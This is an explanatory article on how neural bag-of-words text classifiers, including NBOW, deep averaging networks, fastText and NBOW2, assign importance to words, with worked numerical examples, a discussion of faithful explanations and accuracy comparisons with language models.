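# Word importance in neural bag-of-words classifiers and what the weights explain

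## How a text classifier uses words, and what counts as explaining it

Text classification sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts emails into spam and not-spam, and a sentiment classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative. Most text classifiers learn from a training set, a collection of texts that people have labelled with the right class, rather than following handwritten rules. People who rely on a classifier often want to know which words led to a particular decision.

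Neural bag-of-words (NBOW) models seem well suited to explaining how a classifier uses words. An NBOW model represents each word as a list of numbers, averages the lists for the words in a text and uses the average to classify the text. NBOW2, a 2016 extension, also learns a number between 0 and 1 for each word, meant to express how much the word matters for the task. Whether that number explains anything depends on what "matters" means, and "word importance" can mean at least four things. Simpler classifiers are enough to show the differences between them.

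### A review as a sum of word weights

A bag of words represents a text by which words occur in it and how often, ignoring their order. For the invented review "Great cast, great music, awful plot", the bag holds "great" twice and the other four words once each. "Awful cast, great music, great plot" has the same bag, so a classifier that works from the bag alone must treat the two reviews alike.

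A linear classifier has one weight for every word in its vocabulary, positive if the word counts towards the positive class and negative if it counts against. It multiplies each weight by the number of times the word occurs, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. With some made-up weights, the sum looks like this:

| Word | Count | Weight | Count × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2 | +1.2 | +2.4 |
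| cast | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| music | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| awful | 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| plot | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| (bias) | | | +0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.5** |

The total is the logit, the classifier's raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. With two classes, the logit z is the log-odds of the positive class, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that class. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts z to p. Here a logit of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62, so the classifier labels the review positive, but with low confidence.

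With three or more classes, each word has a separate weight for each class, and each class gets its own logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which yields probabilities that add up to 1. In the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of a three-way sentiment task in which an exclamation mark has weights of 3.5 for positive, 3.1 for negative and −5.3 for neutral. The exclamation mark matters to this classifier mainly as evidence against neutral, and it would be odd to call it positive or negative when those two weights are so close.

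Training finds the weights by reducing a loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is. This is usually cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If the classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.70, the loss is 0.36 when the review is positive and 1.2 when it is negative. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

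For a linear classifier, the slope for each word's weight is the error in the predicted probability times the word's count in the text. So a text changes only the weights of the words it contains, and the direction of the change depends on the text's label, not on what the words mean. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, all weights start at zero, and the first training review is a positive one with three words from a list of positive words and two from a list of negative words. One step raises both weights, to 0.15 for positive words and 0.10 for negative words. Only further reviews, with many negative words and negative labels, would push the weight for negative words below zero. By the same mechanism, a word that happens to occur in just one class can end up with a very high weight. This is a form of overfitting, and designers usually counter it by adding a penalty on large weights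 to the loss.

### Weights that ignore the task

People were weighting words long before they trained classifiers this way. Search engines needed to know which words set a document apart, and the standard answer was tf-idf, a weight computed from counts. Magdy (2025), in course slides from the University of Edinburgh, gives the weight of a word in a text as

(1 + log₁₀ tf) × log₁₀(N / df)

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection, and df is the number of texts that contain the word. The right-hand factor, the idf, rewards rarity. In a collection of a million texts, a word found in only one of them has an idf of 6, a word found in 100 has an idf of 4, and "the", found in all of them, has an idf of 0.

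None of the standard variants of the formula contains a class label, so Moreo Fernández, Esuli and Sebastiani (2019) call tf-idf unsupervised in *Learning to Weight for Text Classification*. Replacing every "positive" label in a training set with "negative", or labeling the reviews by author instead of by sentiment, would not change any tf-idf value.

A measure that does use the labels is information gain: how many bits of information the presence or absence of a word supplies, on average, for guessing the class. Suppose a collection has 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and consider three words with invented counts:

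| Word | Positive reviews with it | Negative reviews with it | idf | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| dreadful | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| awful | 20 | 180 | 0.7 | 0.13 |

Idf ranks "Tuesday" and "dreadful" equally and "awful" last. Information gain ranks "awful" far ahead because it is common and concentrated in one class, while "Tuesday" doesn't help distinguish the classes.

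Label-aware weights do not always improve a classifier. Moreo Fernández and colleagues recount that a first attempt in 2003 to replace idf with information gain and similar measures brought no consistent improvement over tf-idf, and that later work produced no clear winner. They suggest this is because researchers had designed these measures to rank words, and a ranking does not determine how large the weights should be. For example, information gain and its cube put words in the same order but give very different weights. They instead learned the weighting function from the training data, and in their experiments it outperformed the earlier formulas.

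### Word vectors

The linear classifier above is also limited because it learns about "awful" and "dreadful" separately, so a thousand reviews containing "awful" contribute nothing to the weight of "dreadful". *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) notes that linear classifiers do not share parameters among features, which may hurt performance when some classes have few examples.

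Word vectors, also called embeddings, offer a way around this. Each is a list of numbers, typically 50 to 1,000, that a model uses to represent a word. They are based on the distributional hypothesis that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, give the example of "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green like spinach.

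The simplest word vectors consist of counts of neighbouring words. In Wikipedia, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice. The same two counts are 5 and 1,670 for "digital", and 5 and 3,325 for "information". Two vectors can be compared by their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Jurafsky and Martin add a third count, for the neighbour "data", and get a cosine of 0.996 between "information" and "digital" and 0.018 between "information" and "cherry".

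Word2vec, a popular program for making shorter vectors, replaces the counting with a small classifier, which it trains to tell a word's real neighbours from randomly drawn words. When the text contains "apricot jam", training moves the vector for "apricot" closer to a vector that represents "jam" as a neighbour, and further from those of random words such as "Tolstoy". The program never compares "apricot" with "peach", but "peach" also appears beside "jam", so training moves the vectors for both words towards the same place and they end up close together.

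A classifier built on such vectors can handle "dreadful" if it has learned how to treat similar words. But "great" and "awful" appear in similar contexts (both come before "film"), so their vectors may start out too close together for sentiment classification. Further training on labelled reviews can move them apart. Using these vectors also makes the classifier harder to explain. The individual entries of a word2vec vector have no clear meaning, so there is no longer one readable weight per word, and recovering something like it takes some algebra.

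### Four questions about one word

How important is the word "awful"? The question could be any of these:

1. How informative is the word in general? The answer depends on the collection of texts, and tf-idf is one attempt at it.
2. How useful is the word for a task? Now the labels count as well, as they do in information gain.
3. How much does a given model rely on the word? That depends on the weights the model ended up with.
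4. How much did the word move one decision? That depends on the model and the text together.

A word's usefulness can differ from a classifier's reliance on it because words carry overlapping information. If "waste" and "time" nearly always appear together in bad reviews, one classifier can put all its weight on "waste" while another splits the weight between the two. They will make nearly the same predictions, and the information gain of "waste" is the same in both cases, but the first classifier relies on the word more.

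It is easy to confuse how much a classifier relies on a feature with how much that feature affects a particular decision. Jurafsky and Martin write that a weight represents how important a feature is to the classification decision, and they recommend inspecting the size of weights as one way to understand why a classifier decided as it did. Their worked example shows the limits of this approach. It scores a film review on six features, including the counts of positive words (weight 2.5) and negative words (−5.0), the presence of an exclamation mark (2.0) and the logarithm of the review's length (0.7). The logit is 0.833, which gives a 0.70 probability that the review is positive. The exclamation mark feature contributes nothing despite its fairly large weight, because the review has no exclamation mark. Length has the second-smallest weight in magnitude, yet it adds 0.7 × 4.19 = 2.93 to the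 logit. Without it, the logit would be −2.10 and the review would be classified as negative.

Part of the problem is scale. The textbook advises rescaling features whose ranges differ widely, which makes their weights easier to compare, but the weights still don't explain why a particular review was classified as it was.

A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all texts, while a local explanation accounts for a single decision. In the table for the invented review, the column of weights is global and the column of products is local. An attribution method gives each input word a score for its part in a model's output. The course slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) describe such methods in local terms, as highlighting the words that were important for a given text. For a linear classifier, each word's score is its count multiplied by its weight. More complicated models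 need estimates, which methods such as LIME and Shapley values provide. The numbers that NBOW2 learns are global because each word has the same number in every text.

### Faithfulness

The words that a method highlights may not be the ones that produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They think it is dangerous to confuse the two. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

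They also imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no part in the model's reasoning. So users' success cannot measure faithfulness. Human opinion of the explanation cannot measure it either, because anyone able to judge whether the explanation matched the model would not have needed it.

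The most common test of whether an explanation is faithful is erasure, which deletes the words the explanation ranks highest and measures how the output changes. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes a version in which a larger fall in the model's confidence indicates a more faithful explanation. The linear classifier does perfectly on this kind of test because each word adds its part independently of the others. Deleting "awful" from the invented review raises the logit by exactly 2.0, which takes the probability of "positive" from 0.62 to 0.92. Jacovi and Goldberg call this independence the linearity assumption and point out, without endorsing it, that explanations by highlighted words generally rely on it. The assumption is true by construction for a linear bag-of-words classifier, but not for most neural networks.

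Another test is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work for the point that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same when the model's weights are randomised. Tf-idf and information gain both fail this test because they are computed from the data alone, even though information gain uses the labels. They may be good measures of a word's informativeness or usefulness, but they cannot explain a classifier.

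The word weights in NBOW2 are part of the model, but that alone doesn't show that they explain its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing, and that explanations built into a model should face the same tests as explanations added afterwards. They also doubt that any explanation simpler than the model will be faithful on every input, so they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some texts but not others.

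There is still no settled way to measure the degree. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the existing tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. With a large language model, there is little to check these proxies against. But an averaging classifier is small enough that we can write out the whole computation and compare a word's score with its actual effect on the output.

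## The averaging model and the word scores inside it

An NBOW model stores a vector v_w for every word in its vocabulary, and an output vector W_k and a bias b_k for every class k. It classifies a text of n words in three steps:

1. It looks up the vector of each word.
2. It averages the vectors: z = (1/n) Σ v_w. A word that occurs twice enters the sum twice.
3. It computes a logit for each class, W_k·z + b_k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With the output vectors stacked into a matrix W, this is softmax(Wz + b).

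This version comes from *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification* (Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2015). Its word vectors had 300 entries, so a two-class model had 300 parameters for each word in the vocabulary and only 602 others.

Training works as it does for a linear classifier, except that it moves both the word vectors and the output vectors. With two classes, the output vectors affect the probabilities only through their difference, the class direction u = W_positive − W_negative. If the model gives a positive review a probability p of being positive, one training step moves the vector of each word in the review along u, by an amount proportional to (1 − p)/n for each occurrence. It also moves u along z, by an amount proportional to 1 − p. A negative review moves both in the opposite direction. For a word equally common in both kinds of review,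 the changes to its vector roughly cancel.

### One score per word and class

Multiplying an average by W_k gives the same result as multiplying each vector by W_k and then averaging. So the logit for class k is

b_k + (1/n) Σ W_k·v_w

The number W_k·v_w depends on the word and the class but not on the rest of the text. After training, one could replace the vectors with a table of these numbers for every word and class without changing the classifier's predictions. An NBOW model is therefore a linear bag-of-words classifier whose inputs are the words' shares of the text rather than their counts.

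With two classes, each word needs only one score, u·v_w, and its contribution to the logit is that score times its count, divided by n. Here is the review "Great cast, great music, awful plot" again, with invented two-number vectors and u = (6, −6):

| Word | v_w | u·v_w | Count | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1.3, 0.1) | 7.2 | 2 | +2.4 |
| cast | (0.5, 0.3) | 1.2 | 1 | +0.2 |
| music | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.6 | 1 | +0.1 |
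| awful | (−1.2, 0.8) | −12.0 | 1 | −2.0 |
| plot | (0.2, 0.5) | −1.8 | 1 | −0.3 |
| (bias) | | | | +0.1 |
| **Total** | | | | **+0.5** |

The contributions and the probability of 0.62 are the same as those of the linear classifier in the earlier table. The two classifiers would differ on a longer review. In a 60-word review, a single "awful" would contribute −0.2 in the averaging model but still −2.0 in the linear classifier, which works from counts.

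The scores are exact, but their signs are less meaningful than they look. Adding 1.8 to every word's score and subtracting 1.8 from the bias leaves every prediction unchanged, because the average rises by as much as the bias falls. The score for "plot", however, moves from −1.8 to zero, so the word now looks neutral. The model's predictions fix only the differences between words' scores. Where zero falls depends on the starting vectors and on any penalty on large weights. When there are several classes, adding the same amount to a word's score for every class also changes no probability. A word's positive score for the class "sport" therefore means little until it is compared with the word's scores for the other classes.

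### What the vectors add

One purpose of the word vectors in this linear classifier is to restrict the table of scores. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, which introduced the fastText program, describes its averaging classifier as a linear model with a rank constraint. The score table has a row for each word and a column for each class, and it is the product of the word vectors and the output vectors. If the vectors have d entries, the table's rank is at most d, so every column is a weighted sum of the same d columns.

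In one of fastText's tests, the task was to predict a photo's tags from its title and caption. There were 312,116 tags and 297,141 words, so a full table would need about 93 billion weights. Using vectors with 200 entries reduces that to about 122 million. Shorter vectors were less accurate. With 50 entries, the program's first guess was right for 31.2% of photos, compared with 41.1% with 200 entries.

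With two classes and 300-entry word vectors, though, the constraint has no effect, because any column of scores can be written as u·v_w if training is free to choose the vectors. A two-class NBOW model can express exactly what a linear classifier on word shares can, so any advantage must come from how training arrives at the scores.

There is such an advantage, because training on a text now also changes the scores of words that are not in it. Each step also moves u towards or away from z, which changes the score of every word in the vocabulary in proportion to v_w·z. If "dreadful" has the vector (−1.1, 0.8), close to that of "awful", then training on reviews that contain "awful" lowers the score of "dreadful" as well. In the example above, "dreadful" would get −11.4 even if no training review contained it.

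This works only if words with similar vectors play similar roles in the task. That could be a problem for sentiment, because the vectors for "great" and "awful" are close together. Iyyer and colleagues checked this with GloVe vectors, which are built from counts of neighbouring words in a large web crawl. They trained a logistic regression on the vectors of 3,000 positive and negative words, and it correctly classified over 95% of 1,000 others. So even if vectors for opposite words lie close together, a classifier trained on a sample of the words can find a direction that separates them.

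The accuracies that Iyyer and colleagues report on three datasets show how much this helps. Rotten Tomatoes is a set of 10,662 single sentences from film reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) adds labels for the phrases inside such sentences, and IMDB has 25,000 full reviews for training.

| Model | Rotten Tomatoes | SST, 5 classes | SST, 2 classes | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBOW, random starting vectors | 76.2 | 42.3 | 81.4 | 88.9 |
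| NBOW, GloVe starting vectors | 79.0 | 43.6 | 83.6 | 89.0 |
| Deep averaging network, GloVe | 80.3 | 47.7 | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| Convolutional network | 81.1 | 47.4 | 88.1 | – |
| Linear classifier with word pairs | 79.4 | – | – | 91.2 |

Starting from GloVe vectors adds 2.8 points on Rotten Tomatoes and 0.1 on IMDB. This is roughly what one would expect if the vectors mainly make up for missing examples, since the long IMDB reviews already supply plenty. The last row is also a reason not to expect too much of vectors. It is an older linear classifier that uses no vectors but has a weight for each pair of adjacent words, and it beats every other model in the table on IMDB.

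### Sums, phrases and maxima

The name "neural bag-of-words" comes from Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014), *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*, where it refers to a family of models that combine word vectors without regard to order. As a baseline for their own network, they tested a version that summed the vectors instead of averaging them. It then applied tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, to each entry of the sum before the softmax. This baseline scored 80.5% on the two-class SST task, against 86.8% for their convolutional network.

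Both differences from the 2015 version affect the word scores. Pasting a review in twice doubles the sum but does not change the average, so a summing model's output becomes more extreme as texts get longer. Tanh is also not linear. Once its output for an entry of the sum is near the limit, another "great" barely changes it, so this first NBOW did not have exact word scores. Iyyer and colleagues say in a footnote that averaging did better than summing in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

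FastText keeps the average and the linear output, but it can average vectors for n-grams, which are sequences of n adjacent words, along with those for single words. "Not good" then has its own vector and score, and the decomposition still holds, with a score for each word and n-gram. To save memory, fastText assigns n-grams to a fixed number of slots, 10 million if it uses only word pairs, so unrelated pairs can share a slot and therefore a score. Adding word pairs raised accuracy from 91.2% to 94.6% on two-class Amazon reviews and from 91.5% to 92.5% on AG News, a set of news stories in four topics. A 29-layer convolutional network reached 95.7% on the Amazon reviews and 91.3% on AG News. One pass through the Amazon data took that network seven hours on a GPU and fastText ten seconds on a CPU.

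Word pairs improved accuracy more for sentiment than for topics, and Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in *Baseline Needs More Love*. They trained an LSTM, a network that processes words in sequence, on texts with shuffled words and tested it on texts in normal order. On Yahoo Answers questions, classified by topic, accuracy rose from 72.78% to 72.89%. On Yelp reviews, classified by sentiment, it fell from 95.11% to 93.49%, close to the 93.59% of their averaging model. A model that ignores word order therefore loses almost no accuracy on topics and a percentage point or two on long reviews.

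Shen and colleagues also replaced the average with a maximum. In their SWEM-max model, each entry of z is the largest value that any word in the text has in that position. Most words never supply a maximum, and after training most entries in the word vectors were close to zero. Words with large values in the same position formed recognisable groups. The five words with the highest values in one position were "philipdru", "justices", "impeached", "impeachment" and "neocons". In another position, the words with the highest values were chemistry terms, although the dataset has no chemistry class.

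They call the result more interpretable, which is true of the vectors, but it makes the word scores harder to interpret. Each position of z comes from one identifiable word, so we can still tell which words produced a logit. But whether a word supplies the maximum depends on what else is in the text. "Impeached" might account for much of the logit in one text and for none of it in another where "impeachment" has a higher value, so there is no fixed table of word scores. Using the maximum alone was also slightly less accurate than using the average on Yahoo and Yelp, though joining the two vectors end to end beat either one.

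### Hidden layers and the end of the exact sum

A deep averaging network (DAN) starts with the same average and passes it through extra layers before the softmax. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a non-linear function. Iyyer and colleagues, who proposed the design, used three layers of 300 units for sentiment. Their non-linear function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

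That function alone is enough to stop the score from being a sum of separate word scores, because a word's effect now depends on the other words. Suppose "great" raises the input to one unit by 0.5. If the other words bring the input to 1.0, the unit's output rises by 0.5. If they bring it to −1.0, the output stays at zero and "great" has no effect through that unit.

To show which words a deep averaging network (DAN) treats as positive or negative, Iyyer and colleagues fed it each word as a one-word text. With a neural bag-of-words (NBOW) model, this would return the word's exact score plus the bias, but with a DAN it gives the word's effect in isolation, which may differ from its effect in a sentence.

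"Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification" argues that the layers magnify small differences in the average. The paper replaces the last word of "the film's performances were awesome" with "cool", "okay", "underwhelming" and "the worst", and measures how much the values in each layer of a five-layer deep averaging network change. In the plain average, the size of the change was not meaningfully related to sentiment. With each further layer, the negative replacements moved the values further from the original than the positive ones did.

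The test adds up changes in all directions, whereas the output of a two-class NBOW model depends only on the change along u. Two replacements can move the average equally far and still have opposite effects on the logit, so NBOW may still be able to tell "awesome" from "underwhelming". The test does show that a DAN's layers rearrange the space so that sentiment accounts for more of the distance.

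Accuracy is a better measure of how much the layers help. They add 4.1 points on five-class SST, but 1.3 on Rotten Tomatoes and 0.4 on IMDB. Similarly, when Shen and colleagues replaced the non-linear classifier on top of their pooled vectors with a linear one, accuracy fell from 73.53% to 73.18% on Yahoo and from 93.76% to 93.66% on Yelp. On long texts, a model can therefore give exact word scores with very little loss of accuracy.

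DAN training also uses word dropout, which removes a random 30% of the words from each text before averaging. A text of n words has 2^n possible subsets, so the network rarely gets the same input twice. Dropping a word like "horrible" can remove the evidence for the label, but most words carry little evidence either way. Word dropout added almost 3 points on a set of history quiz questions and made a negligible difference for sentiment.

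### Vector length as a hidden importance weight

A word's score in a two-class model is the length of u times the length of v_w times the cosine of the angle between them. Doubling the length of a word's vector doubles its score. NBOW can therefore make a word matter more or less without a separate importance weight, and one might hope to measure a word's importance by the length of its vector.

Iyyer and colleagues found no significant difference in vector length between stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") and the words in a sentiment lexicon. They had expected training a DAN to shorten the vectors of stopwords and lengthen those of words like "awesome" and "horrible".

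Yet other work ties length closely to informativeness. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied skip-gram, the word2vec method described earlier. They measured how much the presence of a word w changes the probabilities of its neighbours:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) ln( p(w′|w) / p(w′) )

Here p(w′) is the overall frequency of word w′, p(w′|w) is its frequency near w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The value is 0.04 for "the", since almost any word can appear near it, and 10.31 for "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings. Oyama and colleagues call this quantity information gain, but it is based on neighbouring words, unlike the label-based measure of the same name.

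Under their theory, KL(w) should grow with the squared length of the word's vector, at least after some centring and rescaling. A word's skip-gram vector determines which neighbours the model predicts for it. If the vector is near the average of all vectors, the model predicts neighbours at about their overall frequencies, and the further the vector lies from the average, the more the predictions differ from those frequencies. Even the raw squared lengths followed KL(w) closely in a corpus of 17 million words, where a straight line explained 83% of the variation among words with over 1,000 occurrences.

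Some of the relationship is an artefact of rarity. A word that occurs ten times has few neighbours, and these will look unusual by chance. Oyama and colleagues estimated and subtracted this effect, and the corrected lengths separated proper nouns from verbs much better. The theory applies only to skip-gram training or networks that predict words through a softmax, and it assumes that training has gone to completion.

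The two findings are compatible because Oyama and colleagues explain vector lengths that come from predicting neighbouring words, while Iyyer and colleagues looked at vectors after training on sentiment labels. In a two-class NBOW model, training on the labels moves word vectors only along u. To make "the" neutral, training only has to remove the component of its vector along u, and nothing in the loss shortens the rest of the vector. This probably explains the DAN result too, although hidden layers complicate the geometry.

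Vector lengths do adapt when the whole average matters. Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, trained word vectors so that the similarity between two sentences' averages would match the similarity computed by a larger model. Any part of the vector for "the" then disturbs the comparison, and the obvious way to reduce this is to shorten the vector. Wada and colleagues report that training adjusted the lengths to the words' influence on sentence meaning. Model2Vec, a program with a similar purpose, adjusts lengths by multiplying each vector by 0.001 / (0.001 + p), where p is the word's frequency. The vector for a word that makes up 5% of all text therefore keeps 2% of its length, and the vector for a one-in-a-million word keeps 99.9%.

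Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues (2026), in *StaRSE*, store the length and direction of each token's vector separately in a Russian model, where a token is a word or piece of a word. For the direction they keep only the sign of each entry, so all directions have the same length and a single number per token sets how strongly it counts in the average. These weights are for sentence meaning in general, so they don't show whether a word matters for telling good reviews from bad ones.

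### Accuracy and cost against language models

Recent benchmarks seldom include NBOW, but they do include linear bag-of-words classifiers, which have the same kind of word scores. In *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025) compared tf-idf versions of these classifiers with language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 22 datasets, after fine-tuning the language models (training them further) on the labelled texts. They put the language models' average advantage at about 7%, but their scores for each dataset suggest more. Llama 3.1 averages about 11 points higher than a linear support vector machine on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights every class equally. The language models took 590 times as long to train and run.

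Results vary widely around the average. On 20 Newsgroups, which sorts messages into 20 topics, the linear model scored 89.8 and Llama 90.4. On short film reviews, the linear model scored 75.9, against 92.0 for Llama and 96.5 for the best language model. The number of classes evidently doesn't predict the gap well. *Large Language Models For Text Classification* (2025) did find language models ahead on a task with several classes and simpler models better value on a task with two, but the two-class task was detecting fake news rather than judging sentiment.

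In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model needs any labelled examples. Their simple classifier was complement naive Bayes, a linear model that computes its weights from how often words and word pairs appear in each class. They gave it about 10,000 labelled texts per task.

| Model | Amazon sentiment | AG News | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement naive Bayes | 88.2 | 89.1 | 71.2 |
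| Qwen3.6-27B, no labelled examples | 97.8 | 89.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.2 | 93.3 | 76.3 |

Without examples, the 27-billion-parameter model only matched naive Bayes on topics, and open models of up to a trillion parameters did no better on AG News. Sada and colleagues conclude that naive Bayes remains the best choice for researchers with labelled data and limited computing power. But in the last row, a smaller language model with the same labels beat naive Bayes by 4 to 9 points, so the ties probably reflect the difficulty of guessing a dataset's topic boundaries without examples rather than a limit on language models' abilities. Some of the language models' lead on Amazon reviews may also come from having those reviews in their training data. On a sentiment task where such overlap was less likely, naive Bayes won by 81.7% to 73.0%.

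Naive Bayes took 0.03 milliseconds per news story, the fine-tuned model 42 milliseconds and the 27-billion-parameter model over 13 seconds. Differences like these are why people still use fastText to filter billions of web pages.

Averaged word vectors have also improved, largely by drawing on the models they compete with. Wada and colleagues extracted theirs from a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer computes a different vector for a word in each context, so they averaged each word's vectors over 100 sentences to get a single one. On a test of sentence similarity, run on an ordinary processor, the averaging model scored 83.1 in 0.4 seconds. The transformer its vectors came from scored 87.2 in 53 seconds, and a model built on Llama 3 scored 88.1 in more than 10,000 seconds.

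## How NBOW2 learns an importance weight for each word

An NBOW model has no separate number for how much a word matters. Sheikh, Illina and colleagues (2016) add one in *Learning Word Importance with the Neural Bag-of-Words Model*. They note that each word vector could be multiplied by the word's tf-idf weight, but tf-idf ignores the labels, and they wanted weights for a particular task. Their neural bag-of-weighted-words model, NBOW2, learns the weights from the labelled texts along with its other parameters.

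### The anchor vector

NBOW2 changes only the averaging step. It multiplies each word vector by an importance weight α_w before adding the vectors up:

z = (1/n) Σ α_w v_w

The weight comes from the word's own vector and one new vector, a:

α_w = sigmoid(v_w·a)

The anchor vector a has as many entries as a word vector and is the same for every word. The output step is still softmax(Wz + b). The entries of a start as random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them together with the word vectors, W and b.

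The formula divides the weighted sum of word vectors by n, the number of words, not by the sum of the weights. A word with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the weighted sum but still reduces the other words' contributions, because it increases n.

A more obvious design would learn a separate weight for each word. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, this would add 20,000 parameters, whereas an anchor vector for 300-entry word vectors adds 300. Sheikh and colleagues give two other reasons for computing the weight from the word vector: words with similar vectors get similar weights, and a word's frequency in the training texts does not bias its weight. The first follows directly from the formula, but the second is only partly true. The formula does not include frequency, and a rare word can get a sensible weight from more common words with similar vectors. But the anchor vector is learned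 in training, and a common word has many more chances to change it than a rare one.

They also describe the weight as a function of the word's distance from a, which is a little loose, because the weight depends on how far the word vector extends in the direction of a. If a is (0, 2), a word whose vector is exactly (0, 2) has a weight of 0.982, while a word at (0, 3) is further away but has a higher weight of 0.998. A vector at right angles to a gets a weight of exactly 1/2, as does a zero vector. A word gets a weight near zero only if its vector extends far in the opposite direction.

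Words with exactly opposite vectors therefore have weights that add up to 1, since sigmoid(−t) = 1 − sigmoid(t). If "great" and "awful" were exact opposites, a weight of 0.9 for one would mean 0.1 for the other. Both can have high weights only if their vectors both point partly in the direction of a. This is probably not much of a problem in practice, because vectors trained on neighbouring words tend to put "great" and "awful" close together, and vectors with 300 entries have room for one direction that separates good from bad and another that separates sentiment words from the rest.

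Sheikh and colleagues also mention tanh and the softmax as ways to turn v_w·a into a weight. Tanh can be negative, which would reverse a word's effect, and the softmax makes each weight depend on the other words in the text. They chose the sigmoid because it converged better and was more accurate in their experiments. Their first model with an anchor vector, described in *Learning to Retrieve Out-of-Vocabulary Words in Speech Recognition* (Sheikh, Illina and colleagues, 2015), used a softmax. In *Modelling Semantic Context of OOV Words in Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, Sheikh, Fohr and colleagues (2017) suggest that the softmax did worse because it gives nearly all the weight to a few words and so ignores too much of the text. With the sigmoid, a word has the same weight in every text, so a single list can give the weights for the whole vocabulary.

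### One forward pass

Suppose a two-class sentiment model has no bias, an anchor vector a = (0, 2) and a class direction u = (1.5, 0). Here is how it would process the invented review "The dull plot":

| Word | v_w | v_w·a | α_w | α_w v_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.1, −1.5) | −3 | 0.047 | (0.00, −0.07) |
| dull | (−2, 1) | 2 | 0.881 | (−1.76, 0.88) |
| plot | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.881 | (0.00, 0.88) |
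| **Sum** | | | | **(−1.76, 1.69)** |

Dividing the unrounded sum by 3 gives z = (−0.5856, 0.5635). The logit is u·z = 1.5 × (−0.5856) = −0.878, so the probability of "positive" is 0.29 and the model labels the review negative. An unweighted average of the same three vectors would give a logit of −0.95 and a probability of 0.28.

In this model, the first entry of each vector carries the sentiment and the second determines the importance weight. "Plot" has the same second entry as "dull", so it gets the same weight even though its score u·v_w is zero.

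### What raises and lowers a weight

The derivative of the loss shows which way training pushes each weight. Let y be 1 if the review's label is positive and 0 if it is negative, and let p be the probability that the model gives to "positive". For cross-entropy loss, the slope with respect to the logit is p − y. The logit is the bias plus (1/n) Σ α_w (u·v_w), so its slope with respect to α_w is (u·v_w)/n for each occurrence of the word. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss L is the product of the two:

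∂L/∂α_w = (p − y)(u·v_w)/n

Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it changes α_w in proportion to (y − p)(u·v_w)/n. In a positive review, y − p is positive, so α_w rises for words with positive scores and falls for words with negative ones, while a negative review has the opposite effect. A weight therefore rises when the word's score points to the right label and falls when it points to the wrong one. The change is larger when the prediction is further off, the score is larger in magnitude or the text is shorter.

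For a word like "great", which occurs mostly in positive reviews, the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones at first, then shrink as the model's predictions for those reviews improve. A neutral word gets little push on balance. If its score is zero, every push is zero. If its score is not zero but the word is equally common in both kinds of review, the pushes tend to cancel. Suppose the neutral word "film" has a score of +1 and occurs once in a positive review and once in a negative one, each ten words long. If the model gives the reviews probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 of being positive, the pushes are +0.03 and −0.03. If the word's positive score has raised those probabilities to 0.75 and 0.35, the pushes become +0.025 and −0.035, and the weight falls slightly.

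But training can also correct "film" by moving its score to zero. After that, the gradient doesn't directly change its weight, however high it is. So the gradient raises the weights of words whose scores help, but it can leave a high weight on a word whose score is zero. This supports a weaker claim than the one Sheikh and colleagues make, that learning word vectors through the weighted sum "ensures" higher weights for the words that drive the classification.

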